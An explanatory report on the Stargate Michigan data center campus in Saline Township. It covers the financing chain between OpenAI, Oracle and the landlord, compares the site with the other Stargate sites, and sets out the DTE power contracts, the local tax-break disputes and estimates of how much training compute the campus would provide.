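# Stargate Michigan, the US Stargate data centers and the race for AI computing power

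## How Stargate and the OpenAI–Oracle capacity deals work

Stargate Michigan is a data center campus under construction in Saline Township, a farming community near Ann Arbor. It will have three single-story buildings of 550,000 square feet each, filled with AI chips for OpenAI to use, and will draw more than a gigawatt of electricity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Related Digital, the property company developing the site, announced it in October 2025 together with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Oracle, a database company that now also rents out computing power. By June 2026 builders were working on all three buildings and had nearly finished the first, according to Oracle (2026).

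OpenAI counts the campus as part of Stargate, its program of very large AI data centers. President Donald Trump announced Stargate at the White House on January 21, 2025, alongside the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. The plan was to spend up to $500 billion on 10 gigawatts of US capacity by 2029, starting with $100 billion. A joint venture, Stargate LLC, owned by those three companies and the investment firm MGX, was to carry out the plan. SoftBank took charge of the venture's finances and OpenAI of its operations. According to press reports at the time, SoftBank and OpenAI would each invest $19 billion for a 40% stake, and Oracle and MGX would each invest $7 billion.

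The Stargate name is now used well beyond the joint venture, and most sites that carry it rest on separate contracts between OpenAI, a cloud provider and a builder. Construction at the first site, in Abilene, Texas, began in the second quarter of 2024, more than six months before the White House event. A partnership of Crusoe, Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure owns the Abilene project and leases it to Oracle. In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Stargate venture had raised none of its $500 billion, but work at Abilene continued, so funding has to be assessed site by site.

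### The chain of contracts at Saline

At Saline, OpenAI pays Oracle, Oracle pays a landlord, and the landlord pays bondholders.

The landlord is RD Michigan Property Owner I LLC, a company set up to own this one campus and backed by a joint venture of Related Digital and funds of the asset manager Blackstone. Related Digital (2026) put the cost of the campus at $16 billion when it announced the financing in April 2026, and the deal closed on April 30, according to Gibson Dunn (2026), the developer's law firm. Most of the money is debt, which Paul Hastings (2026), the law firm that advised the banks selling it, describes as $14 billion of senior secured notes that pay 7.5% a year and fall due in 2045. "Secured" means that the lenders have a claim on the property if the landlord defaults. PIMCO, one of the world's largest bond managers, bought about $10 billion of the notes, as The Next Web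 reported in *Oracle needed the world's biggest bond fund*. The other $2 billion or so is equity, which Arámburo (2026), in *Related Digital secures financing for $16 billion Oracle data center in Michigan*, attributes to Blackstone.

Interest on $14 billion at 7.5% is $1.05 billion a year. Oracle is the landlord's only tenant, so its rent has to cover at least that much.

After the developer hands over the buildings, Oracle will equip and operate the campus for OpenAI, according to *Oracle is Set to Power on New Data Center in Michigan* (Pitcock, 2025), written by an Oracle executive. Oracle also pays for all the electricity, the new transmission lines and a substation. Its contract with the local utility, DTE, runs for more than 17 years, and the trade magazine ENR reported that the formal buyer is an Oracle subsidiary called Green Chile Ventures. The length of the lease is less clear,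 but Oracle forecasts local tax revenue from the campus for "the better part of two decades", which suggests a lease of about that length.

The largest cost is likely to be the chips, networking and other equipment that goes into the buildings after handover, rather than the rent or the power. By July 2026 the estimate for the whole project had passed $43 billion, according to *Saline Township to vote on 12-year tax break* (Braddock, 2026). The landlord's financing accounts for $16 billion of that, and the equipment probably accounts for the remaining $27 billion.

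Under the 2025 plans, Oracle will own the equipment at Saline. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey of the US sites by a research group that tracks computing capacity, lists Oracle as the hardware owner there and at four other sites. Oracle's co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk has since said that the company could lease chips or let customers bring their own, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch Amid Underwhelming Oracle Quarter, Massive AI Buildout*. By August 2026, customer-supplied hardware was one of the ways Oracle was funding its expansion, TechRepublic reported in *Oracle's AI Data Center Funding Tests OCI Delivery Timelines* (2026). Oracle may therefore not own the chips in every rack at Saline.

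OpenAI, at the top of the chain, pays Oracle for computing power under a contract worth about $300 billion over roughly five years for all the sites it covers. OpenAI doesn't own the land or the buildings and, if the plan holds, won't own the chips either.

### Who bears the loss

Neither the Saline lease nor the OpenAI contract is public, so the answer has to be inferred from the structure of the deals and the terms the companies and their lenders have disclosed.

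If OpenAI cannot pay, Oracle bears the loss, because it still owes rent to the landlord and has a long power contract with DTE. Parameter, a stock-market news site, describes the OpenAI contract as non-cancelable, but Oracle's legal claim would be worth little if OpenAI had no money. Even if OpenAI pays every bill, its contract ends before Oracle's obligations do. At Abilene, lenders hold debt secured by a 15-year Oracle lease, according to the trade site Construction Owners, while the OpenAI contract lasts about five years. Oracle has to find a customer for the remaining ten years, when the chips will be old.

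If OpenAI were unable to pay, Oracle could try to rent the capacity to somebody else. There is some evidence that this can work, since Microsoft quickly took over a site next to Abilene that OpenAI had given up. But computing power was in short supply at the time. The most likely reason for OpenAI being unable to pay is that demand for AI had fallen short of expectations, in which case other tenants would also be scarce.

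The landlord and its lenders lose money only if Oracle itself stops paying. Equity investors would take the first losses, but they supplied only $2 billion of the $16 billion. Bondholders would then have to recover what they could from three very specialized buildings. DTE's other customers have some protection because the power contract includes credit and collateral requirements.

A long delay at the site would hurt the landlord and lenders before it hurt Oracle. Tenants normally start paying rent when they receive a building, while interest on the bonds starts at once. Projects like this usually set aside money for interest during construction, but a long delay would use it up. Oracle would lose too, since it cannot bill OpenAI for chips that have nowhere to run. According to AI Directory, some bond buyers worried about delay, and about Oracle leaving, because Oracle is a tenant and not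 a co-owner. They asked for yields more than a percentage point above those on Oracle's own bonds due in 2040, and wanted to remove a clause that let the landlord repay early. Part of that extra yield may compensate buyers for holding a bond that is hard to resell, but part of it reflects their judgment that the campus is a riskier debtor than Oracle.

### The deals, from July 2025 to August 2026

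Saline is part of a July 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Oracle to develop 4.5 gigawatts of Stargate capacity beyond Abilene. The price emerged in September. Oracle disclosed that it had added $317 billion of future contract revenue in the quarter to August 31, partly because of a contract with OpenAI that starts in 2027, and its shares rose more than 40% in a day, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI bets $300 billion on Oracle contract to power artificial intelligence expansion*. CreditSights' *Oracle 2025 Analyst Meeting* likewise attributes most of the increase in Oracle's backlog, to $455 billion, to a single five-year contract worth $300 billion.

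On September 23, 2025, OpenAI and its partners named four new sites and promised a fifth in the Midwest, later identified as Port Washington, Wisconsin. They put Stargate's total planned capacity at nearly 7 gigawatts and its investment at more than $400 billion over three years. In October they announced the Saline site, which is part of OpenAI's 4.5-gigawatt agreement with Oracle.

The arrangement is different at two of the September sites, in Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio, where SoftBank was to own the hardware and Oracle has no role. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy also builds and operates the Milam County campus. SoftBank takes the position that Oracle holds at Saline, but it is also a large investor in OpenAI, so a failure by OpenAI would hurt it both as the hardware's owner and as an investor.

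OpenAI had planned to expand the Abilene campus from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts, but by April 2026 it had decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere, and Crusoe found a new partner in Microsoft for the adjacent 900-megawatt site. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that plans can change even after construction begins. It also shows that a capacity deal does not tie OpenAI to a particular town, since OpenAI can change locations without changing the total capacity.

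In the largest deal, signed in August 2026, OpenAI took a 20-year lease on a campus at a former uranium processing plant in southern Ohio. SB Energy will own and operate the campus. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* that construction should run through 2032, with the first 800 megawatts of computing capacity due in 2028. SB Energy also plans to build a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines.

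This time OpenAI is leasing directly from the landlord, SB Energy, rather than through Oracle. A landlord might hesitate to build on that scale for a young company without a guarantor, and the chipmaker Nvidia is backing the first 4.25 gigawatts. Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI drops the lease and nobody else wants it, and to pay up to $105 billion if SB Energy then has to sell the site for less than its value. It is also buying a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy. Nvidia has a reason to take the risk because it expects to sell the chips for the campus, but if OpenAI collapsed, Nvidia would lose a large customer and could have to pay out on its guarantee at the same time.

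### Gigawatts, chips and the price of the contract

All these deals are measured in gigawatts, which can refer to either facility power or IT power. Facility power is the most electricity that a whole site can draw, including for cooling and lighting. IT power is the part available to the computing hardware. Facility power divided by IT power is the power usage effectiveness (PUE), so a PUE of 1.0 would mean that all the electricity reached the computers.

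Some people call Saline a 1-gigawatt site and others a 1.4-gigawatt site because the first figure counts only the computing hardware and the second counts the whole facility. If the hardware can draw 988 megawatts and the power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of facility power to hardware power, is 1.4 at peak, the facility needs 988 × 1.4 = 1,383 megawatts. A PUE of 1.4 would be high as a yearly average for a modern data center, but it is reasonable for the hottest hour of the summer at a site with closed-loop cooling, which uses more electricity than evaporating water. Epoch AI uses the same reasoning for the site in Shackelford County, Texas, converting a reported 1.4 gigawatts of IT power into about 2 gigawatts of facility power.

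Power is a poor measure of how much computing a site can do, because chips improve. Epoch AI instead measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the number of 8-bit operations per second that an Nvidia H100 chip can perform. The eight buildings at Abilene each hold about 50,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Epoch AI rates the total of about 400,000 chips at 1.0 million H100e, or 2.5 per chip. It projects 2.9 million H100e for Saline, nearly three times as much computing with about a sixth more power, because it assumes that chips will keep getting more efficient until Saline is full.

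With the units in hand, the Oracle contract can be turned into a price. Spread evenly, $300 billion over five years and 4.5 gigawatts is

$300 billion ÷ (5 years × 4.5 GW) ≈ $13 billion per gigawatt-year.

The actual payments will not be even, because the contract starts in 2027, most of the sites will fill up over the following two years, and OpenAI will presumably pay for capacity as it arrives. It is also unclear whether the contract's 4.5 gigawatts are facility power or IT power. If they are facility power, then at a PUE of 1.4 they include only 3.2 gigawatts of IT power, and a gigawatt-year of IT power costs nearly $19 billion. Epoch AI's estimates for the four Oracle sites outside Abilene weakly suggest that the figure is IT power. They add up to 6.9 gigawatts of facility power, or 4.9 gigawatts of IT power at the same PUE, which is much closer to 4.5. But nobody has said that the contract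 covers exactly those four sites.

On the IT reading, Saline would bring Oracle about $13 billion a year, or $66 billion over five years. Most of the deal's risk falls in the first years, because the project is estimated to cost $43 billion and Oracle would need a little over three years of payments from OpenAI to recover the cost of building and equipping the campus. Covering electricity and interest as well would take longer.

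### Investors' doubts and Oracle's reply

Oracle has to spend before it gets paid, and lenders began to worry soon after its shares surged in September 2025. By the end of November 2025, its net debt, including leases, had reached about $105 billion, up from $78 billion a year earlier, and Morgan Stanley expected roughly $290 billion by 2028. In February 2026 Oracle announced that it would raise up to $50 billion and said it was "highly confident" OpenAI could raise funds and meet its commitments. Oracle's shares opened higher but closed lower. Roytburg (2026), in *Oracle said it was 'highly confident in OpenAI's ability to raise funds'*, attributed the fall to the reminder that the infrastructure was for OpenAI. By the time of the Saline bond sale in April, US banks were retreating from Oracle's data centers, according to the investment bank TD Cowen, which helps explain why a bond manager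 anchored the deal. In July the rating agency S&P cut Oracle to one notch above junk.

EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026) reports that Oracle's capital spending in the quarter to August 31, 2026, was $28.5 billion, while its operations brought in $23.1 billion in cash, a shortfall of $5.4 billion. Customers' advance payments made up $11.4 billion of the cash from operations, and without them the shortfall would have been $16.8 billion. Oracle had also signed $288 billion of leases, nearly all for data centers, that had not yet taken effect and so did not appear on its balance sheet. But it also had $664 billion of contracted future revenue, and expected to book about 13% of that, some $86 billion, within a year. In October, the price of a five-year credit default swap on Oracle, a kind of insurance against default, reached 295 basis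 points, so protecting $10 million of its debt cost $295,000 a year.

At its investor day on October 28, Oracle forecast that free cash flow, which was minus $23.7 billion in the year to May 2026, would turn positive in the first half of 2028 and reach $30 billion in the year to May 2029. Analysts had expected it to still be negative that year. Oracle also capped new fundraising at $20 billion through May 2030, half in shares and half in debt. The cap excludes the refinancing of old debt and an earlier $20 billion share sale, according to *甲骨文，大涨10%* (2026), by the Chinese financial news service 财联社. Oracle expects to cover part of its remaining funding needs with supplier credit, customer prepayments and hardware that customers provide themselves, according to Dina (2026) in *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow*. Its shares closed up almost 11% on the news.

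Oracle raised the $20 billion in November. On November 20 it said that it had "secured all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI", that the supplier credit was in place, and that further talks with suppliers were only extra options. Oracle released the statement a minute after US markets closed and dismissed in advance any media reports to the contrary, without naming any (Dina 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*).

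The statement is good evidence that Oracle can finish building, because a company with a credit rating to protect would be reckless to say so publicly if it were false, and Oracle already has the $20 billion. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI can pay. Oracle's plan counts on customer prepayments, and if OpenAI is one of those customers, part of Oracle's funding depends on the company whose ability to pay worried investors in February. Even if Oracle has the money to build the campuses, OpenAI may not be able to pay for them once the contract starts in 2027.

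## The Saline Township campus compared with the other Stargate sites

Most of the computing power in these contracts does not exist yet. Of the seven US Stargate sites that OpenAI and its partners announced in 2025, only Abilene was running by November 2026. Five of the other six are due by the end of 2028.

The table draws on Epoch AI's April 2026 survey, its later pages on individual sites, and Oracle's June account of progress at Saline. Capacity means IT power, except at Milam County and Lordstown, where the April figures are for facility power. At the PUE of 1.4 used for Saline, Milam County's 1.2 gigawatts of facility power would be about 860 megawatts of IT power.

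| Site | Developer | Chip owner | Power source | Running at last update | Planned capacity | Projected H100e | Expected completion | Latest observed progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Oracle | On-site gas and grid | 824 MW | 824 MW | 1.02 million | November 2026 (estimate) | Six of eight buildings delivered by September 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | On-site gas | 0 | 1,400 MW | 3.6 million | November 2028 | Steel framing on three buildings, April 2026 |
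| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle | On-site fuel cells | 0 | 1,750 MW | 5.1 million | End of 2028 | Structural work on main buildings, June 2026 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | Grid | 0 | 902 MW | 2.6 million | End of 2028 | Two buildings about half roofed, July 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | Grid, plus batteries | 0 | 988 MW | 2.9 million | End of 2028 | Work on all three buildings, June 2026 |
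| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | SoftBank | Mostly on-site, type unknown | 0 | 1,200 MW (facility power) | 2.5 million | End of 2028 | Framing and roofing on first building, March 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | Probably grid | 0 | Under 300 MW (facility power) | Under 0.3 million | Unknown | Some land cleared, February 2026 |

Lordstown is mainly a factory for AI servers, which SoftBank runs with the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, and the data center there would be small.

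### Size, chips and dates

Saline is the third largest of the five Oracle sites by planned IT power, with 17% of the 5,864-megawatt total. Its lead over Abilene in computing capacity comes mostly from the newer chips that Epoch AI assumes Oracle will install. Abilene probably uses Nvidia's B200 and B300, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, and gets about 1,240 H100 equivalents from each megawatt. The projection for Saline in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* works out to about 2,900 per megawatt.

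The estimate for Saline depends heavily on the assumed chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects that ten buildings will open between August 2027 and November 2028, with about 2,200 H100e per megawatt in the first five and nearly 3,000 in the later ones. If Oracle filled Saline at the lower rate, the campus would have about 2.2 million H100e instead of 2.9 million. Saline would therefore have less computing power if it opened early, at least until Oracle replaced the chips. Epoch AI has also revised its projections. Between April and July 2026, it lowered Shackelford County from 4.2 million to 3.6 million H100e and raised Doña Ana County from 4.6 million to 5.1 million.

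Epoch AI estimates that capital costs for the Oracle sites range from $31.2 billion at Abilene to $66.3 billion in New Mexico. Each estimate works out to about $38 million per megawatt of IT power, so Epoch AI appears to apply one standard rate. The estimates give a rough cost for each site but can't show whether it costs more to build in Michigan or in Texas.

Some completion dates are also more reliable than others. At Abilene, the firm figure is 618 megawatts, because Magouyrk told investors on September 10 that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings. He gave no date for the other two. Epoch AI estimates that they opened around November 1, assuming they took as long to finish as an earlier building.

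Epoch AI's end-of-2028 date for Saline comes from the campus's power contract and is the latest the contract allows, so the campus could be ready sooner. In its application to state regulators, DTE Electric (2025) planned to start supplying the campus in January 2027 and to reach the full 1.4 gigawatts by December 2027, but Oracle's subsidiary can delay that schedule by up to 12 months in total. *Saline Township Data Center Largest Construction Project in Michigan* (Buck, 2026) reports that the developer expects to have the campus running by early 2028, though DBusiness' *Related Digital’s $16B Saline Township Data Center is Walbridge’s Largest Project Ever* gives an opening date of 2029.

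At Abilene, the first building opened about 16 months after crews began clearing the land, and the whole campus took about 29 months. Crews began clearing the Saline site in December 2025, so at the same pace its first building would open around April 2027 and its last around May 2028. Installing and testing the equipment could take longer at Saline, however, because each building has room for about 330 megawatts of hardware, more than three times as much as a building at Abilene.

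### Grid or on-site power

The sites differ most in where they get electricity. A developer can wait for a utility to connect the campus to the grid or build a power plant on site. Epoch AI expects on-site gas power to cost more but save time by avoiding long queues for grid connections.

At Abilene, an existing 200-megawatt substation was enough for the first two buildings, which opened while work continued on a gas plant and a 1-gigawatt substation. Shackelford County will have a natural gas microgrid, a local network that can supply the campus without the public grid. The New Mexico campus will use up to 2.45 gigawatts of solid-oxide fuel cells made by Bloom, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. This avoids most of the smog-forming pollution of a gas turbine, but the cells still emit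 carbon dioxide. The 2.45 gigawatts is exactly 1.4 times the projected IT power, so if the campus has a PUE of 1.4 on the hottest days, it will need either every cell working or a backup source.

A gigawatt of gas-fired generation running all year produces 8.76 million megawatt-hours and, at about 0.45 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, emits roughly 4 million tonnes. A campus on the grid can cause similar emissions, but they are harder to trace because the utility meets the extra demand with whichever plants have spare capacity. At Port Washington, solar, wind and battery storage are planned to provide 70% of the power.

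The projected dates show little sign that on-site power saves time. Epoch AI's timelines show about 39 months from the first land clearing to the last building at Shackelford County, 37 at Saline and 36 at Port Washington. This is weak evidence, because some of the dates are deliberately cautious and the developers who chose gas may not have been able to get a quick grid connection. Saline did have one, with its first power due about 13 months after land clearing began.

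DTE could offer that schedule partly because it didn't plan to build a new power plant for the campus. It projected that its existing resources would not cover the extra peak demand, plus the required reserve, in every season. It chose to fill the gap with 1,383 megawatts of batteries, equal to the campus's maximum demand. For summer 2030, the regional grid operator expects to count 96% of a battery's capacity toward meeting demand, compared with 11% for wind and 5% for solar. DTE also judged that it could get batteries running in time. Oracle's subsidiary will pay the batteries' full cost over 15 years and receive whatever they earn in the wholesale market, while DTE operates them. Regulators approved the first 332 megawatts in March 2026, according to the Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC goes big on batteries, approving six energy storage contracts* (2026).

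Batteries only shift electricity from one hour to another, and lose some of it in the process. Other plants must generate the power Saline uses, so unless DTE adds renewables quickly, it will have to burn more fuel or buy more power on the market. DTE says it will not delay closing its Monroe power plant, whose last units are due to retire in 2032. DTE's chief executive, Joi Harris, said in October 2025 that Saline would not require new fossil fuel generation, but that each large data center after it could require a new gas plant (Planet Detroit, 2025). Saline may therefore be getting power cheaply and quickly because it came first.

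### The fight over DTE's contracts

Connecting the campus to the grid also exposed DTE's other customers to financial risk. The campus's demand equals about a quarter of DTE's current peak capacity, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center*. If Oracle left early or paid too little, DTE would have large costs to recover, possibly from those customers.

The state's utility regulator, the Michigan Public Service Commission, approved the contracts on December 18, 2025, with conditions. The Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center with conditions* (2025) lists the main protections:

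- The supply contract lasts at least 19 years, compared with the usual five for a new customer of more than a megawatt. About 17 of those years fall after the planned date for full load.
- Oracle's subsidiary has to pay for at least 80% of its contracted demand, or about 1,106 megawatts at full load, even if it uses less.
- If the campus closes early, the subsidiary owes a termination payment of up to ten years of minimum bills.
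- DTE has to absorb any cost of serving the campus that it can't recover from the subsidiary.
- If a shortage forces DTE to cut off customers, it has to reduce or interrupt the data center's supply first.

Oracle guarantees its subsidiary's obligations and must add a letter of credit if its credit rating makes one necessary. That requirement matters more now that S&P rates Oracle one notch above junk. DTE's duty to absorb unpaid costs protects households better, because it doesn't depend on Oracle staying solvent.

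The commission approved all this without a contested case, in which outside parties can examine the contracts and submit testimony. Michigan law allows the commission to skip this step when a change will not raise the cost of service to a utility's customers. Attorney General Dana Nessel, who represents ratepayers in these cases, argues that this exception did not apply. According to the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Briefs Appeal Over MPSC Approval of DTE’s Saline Data Center* (2026), DTE's own filings project a cost increase for at least one category of customer. She also objects that DTE left out transmission costs, blacked out key terms of the contracts and altered the commission's conditions on who covers the costs. The commission denied her petition for a rehearing in March 2026, and she filed her brief in the Michigan Court of Appeals in August. Four environmental groups filed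 a parallel appeal, arguing that the deal exposed customers to nearly $500 million in up-front costs.

The commission and the companies reject this. A commission spokesman told Davidson (2026) that the regulators had read the unredacted contracts and that the deal should save DTE's other customers $300 million a year. The savings would come from spreading the fixed costs of DTE's system over more sales. DTE said it had followed the established process. When OpenAI broke ground in June, it promised in *Building the infrastructure for the Intelligence Age in Michigan* (2026) that the project would pay for its infrastructure and energy and that local customers would not pay more because of it.

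DTE calculated the $300 million figure, which may well be right, but outsiders can't fully check it without seeing the redacted terms. The commission's position is also somewhat circular, because it could skip the hearing only if costs would not rise, and Nessel would have used a hearing to test whether they would. DTE estimates in its application that the new load will lower the cost of service "across all of its customer classes", which could be true of the total even if one class paid more. The text of the law doesn't settle whether that is good enough. If Nessel wins, the contracts go back to the commission for a contested case, but much of the campus may be built by then.

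### The township's vote and the tax break

Saline Township had even less control over the outcome than DTE's customers. In September 2025 its board voted against rezoning the farmland. Related Digital and the landowners sued, accusing the township of exclusionary zoning. Michigan law prohibits local governments from completely banning a lawful land use if there is a demonstrated need for that use and suitable land for it. The township settled within weeks. Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center* (2026) reports that the township agreed to let the project go ahead, and Related Digital agreed to invest $10 million locally, protect water resources and set up a fund for decommissioning the site.

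The settlement also required the township to halve the project's property taxes for 12 years. The two sides valued the project at $4.8 billion when they signed it, but Oracle later applied for the tax break on a valuation of $43 billion. On July 14, 2026, the board granted the break on only the first $4.8 billion. Three days later, the board voted 5–0 to remove the cap after the township's attorney warned that it violated the settlement, Planet Detroit (2026) reported. The board kept a clause that lets it reclaim the money if the project doesn't meet certain conditions.

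Bridge Michigan's *Massive data center wins local tax break* (2026) reports that, at $43 billion, the campus would owe about $294 million a year in property tax, and that the full break is worth half that, $147 million a year. The capped version was worth less than $20 million a year, so removing the cap costs public bodies at least $127 million a year, or about $1.5 billion over 12 years. Most of the loss falls outside the township, since $105 million of the $147 million would have gone to state and local education and $27 million to Washtenaw County.

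The campus would still pay an average of $147 million a year in taxes. That is far more than the $8 million a year for schools and at least $1.6 million for the township that Oracle (2025) expected to provide. The higher valuation increases both the tax break and the tax bill.

In August a resident, Kathryn Haushalter, and her attorney, Ellis Boal, asked the State Tax Commission to deny the tax break. They argue that the township never held the public hearing that state law requires before creating an industrial development district, according to Michigan Advance's *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break, an attorney argues* (2026). The township had scheduled a hearing for September 10, 2025, but its attorney told the board that rejecting the rezoning had made the hearing unnecessary. The board created the district a month later, under the settlement. This argument looks more promising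 than opposing the size of the break, since the settlement itself called for a hearing.

### What the campus costs

Published costs for Saline range from $4.8 billion to more than $43 billion, mostly because they cover different things. The 2025 settlement gives the $4.8 billion figure, and press reports later that year put the project at $7 billion. Neither figure can include many of the chips, because the landlord's financing came to $16 billion in April 2026, before Oracle's equipment. Epoch AI estimates $37.4 billion for the whole campus, including the hardware. Oracle's valuation for the tax application, more than $43 billion, covers land, buildings and personal property such as computers.

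A finished campus therefore costs around $40 billion, and the two estimates that include the chips are within about 15% of each other. The chips don't explain why the price rose from $7 billion to $16 billion. Some of the increase may be interest and fees that the first figure left out, and some may be higher construction costs or a larger project.

### Opposition in Ohio

Lordstown has banned future data centers, but the ban does not undo the Stargate project already there. Saline's board tried and failed to stop its campus before construction. Local officials in both places have had more influence over later development than over the sites OpenAI's partners had already chosen. Only 14% of Americans would support a data center in their own community, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll.

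Ohio's opponents also sought a statewide ban on new large data centers. In 2026 they set out to collect more than 400,000 signatures by July 1 to put it to a vote in November. The cost of tax breaks had become a grievance there too. Fortune (2026) reports that Ohio had expected its data center exemption to cost $136 million in fiscal 2025, based on past use, but that the cost reached $554 million in 2024 and nearly $1.6 billion in 2025. Ohio and Saline Township both made the mistake of agreeing to a tax break before they knew how much equipment it would cover.

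## What gigawatt campuses mean for frontier training and the concentration of compute

If the Saline campus opens as planned, OpenAI's most demanding possible use of it would be to train one model on all its chips at once. The amount of computation in that training run can be estimated from the chips' rated speed.

Epoch AI projects that the finished campus will be capable of 5.70 × 10^21 8-bit operations per second. Chips do not reach their rated speed in training, because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Suppose they average 40% of it for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

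5.70 × 10^21 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 2 × 10^28 operations.

Abilene's chips have a rated speed of 2.02 × 10^21 operations per second, which gives about 7 × 10^27 on the same assumptions.

Both totals are far above the training runs that outsiders have estimated. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run took about 5 × 10^26 operations and produced Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Developers have disclosed little about their more recent models. In the LessWrong forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov estimates that training the largest models of 2026 takes about 1.3 × 10^27 operations and guesses that Anthropic's Mythos 5 is one of them. At 40% utilization, Abilene could do a run of that size in 19 days and Saline in under a week.

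These figures depend on generous assumptions. Nvidia's chips run about half as fast in the more precise 16-bit arithmetic that developers still use for parts of training. At that speed and 30% utilization, Saline's total falls to about 7 × 10^27. The least realistic assumption is that OpenAI would put every chip on one job for more than three months.

A run of 2 × 10^28 operations will also be less unusual by the end of 2028. Nesov expects the largest models of that year to need about that much. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a run of 1.3 × 10^27 operations in 2026 would grow to more than 3 × 10^28 in 2028. So Saline would probably let OpenAI do a run of the size any leading developer will want by then, but it would not put OpenAI years ahead.

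### One campus, many jobs

In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and inference (running finished models for users), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. If OpenAI used Saline the same way, less than a quarter of the campus would be available for final runs, enough for under 5 × 10^27 operations in 100 days.

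A large campus also lets a lab test many more ideas at a realistic scale before it commits to a final run. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could complete 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's a month. Saline is due to have nearly eight times the capacity that Atlanta had then, enough for about 180 such runs a month.

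Reinforcement learning uses inference as part of training. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training then makes the successful approaches more likely. Much of the computation goes into generating the attempts, which chips at different sites can do with little communication between them.

Splitting the main training run is harder, because each site works on its own share of the data and the sites must then combine their model updates over long-distance links. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that Google and OpenAI have done it anyway, training Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 each on several clusters of chips.

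They will soon have more reason to do it. Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, but Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that frontier models will reach this limit around 2027. A developer that waits can use better chips and methods to overtake one that started too early. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will have to add chips faster to keep the computing power used in each run growing at the same pace, at larger campuses or at more of them. On the assumptions used for Saline, the five Oracle sites working together could do about 10^29 operations in 100 days, five times as much as Saline alone.

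Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on March 11, 2026, that the company was training a model at Abilene that he hoped would be the best in the world. Only two of the eight buildings were running then, with about 255,000 H100e. At 40% utilization for 100 days, those two buildings could do 1.7 × 10^27 operations, close to Nesov's figure for the largest models of 2026. The match is only weak support for that figure, because Nesov may have started from similar assumptions about the chips.

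OpenAI has not announced how it will use the Saline campus. When it broke ground there in June, OpenAI said that more compute supports better models and that better infrastructure makes them cheaper to deliver. The campus could be used to train models or to deliver them, and its role could change from month to month.

### Stargate's place among the largest sites

In November 2026, Abilene was the third largest AI data center in the world by IT power and the second largest by computing capacity, according to Epoch AI. The table lists the five largest operating sites, with Saline's planned size for comparison. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX bought.

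| Site | Chip owner | Main users | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1.48 million |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 0.82 million |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1.02 million |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 0.77 million |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 0.77 million |
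| *Stargate Michigan (planned, end of 2028)* | *Oracle* | *OpenAI* | *988 MW* | *2.88 million* |

New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less computing capacity because it runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, which do fewer operations per megawatt. The order of the top two sites by power, Colossus 2 and New Carlisle, is uncertain. On November 6, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, behind New Carlisle. Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, and the two sites differ by less than that.

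Saline's planned 988 megawatts is less than New Carlisle already has and well below the five largest planned sites: Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin (2,263 megawatts), New Carlisle when complete (1,925), Stargate's New Mexico campus (1,750), Meta's Hyperion (1,632) and Colossus 2 when complete (1,531). OpenAI would have access to at least two of those five, the New Mexico campus and Fairwater Wisconsin, where Epoch AI lists it as a user alongside Microsoft. Even with newer chips, Saline may not rank first in computing power, because Hyperion could have 3.7 million H100e at the start of 2028, up to a year before Saline is full.

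### Three measures of concentration

Oracle will own the chips at Saline, OpenAI will use them, and Nvidia will probably supply them, so each company's importance in the industry needs a different measure.

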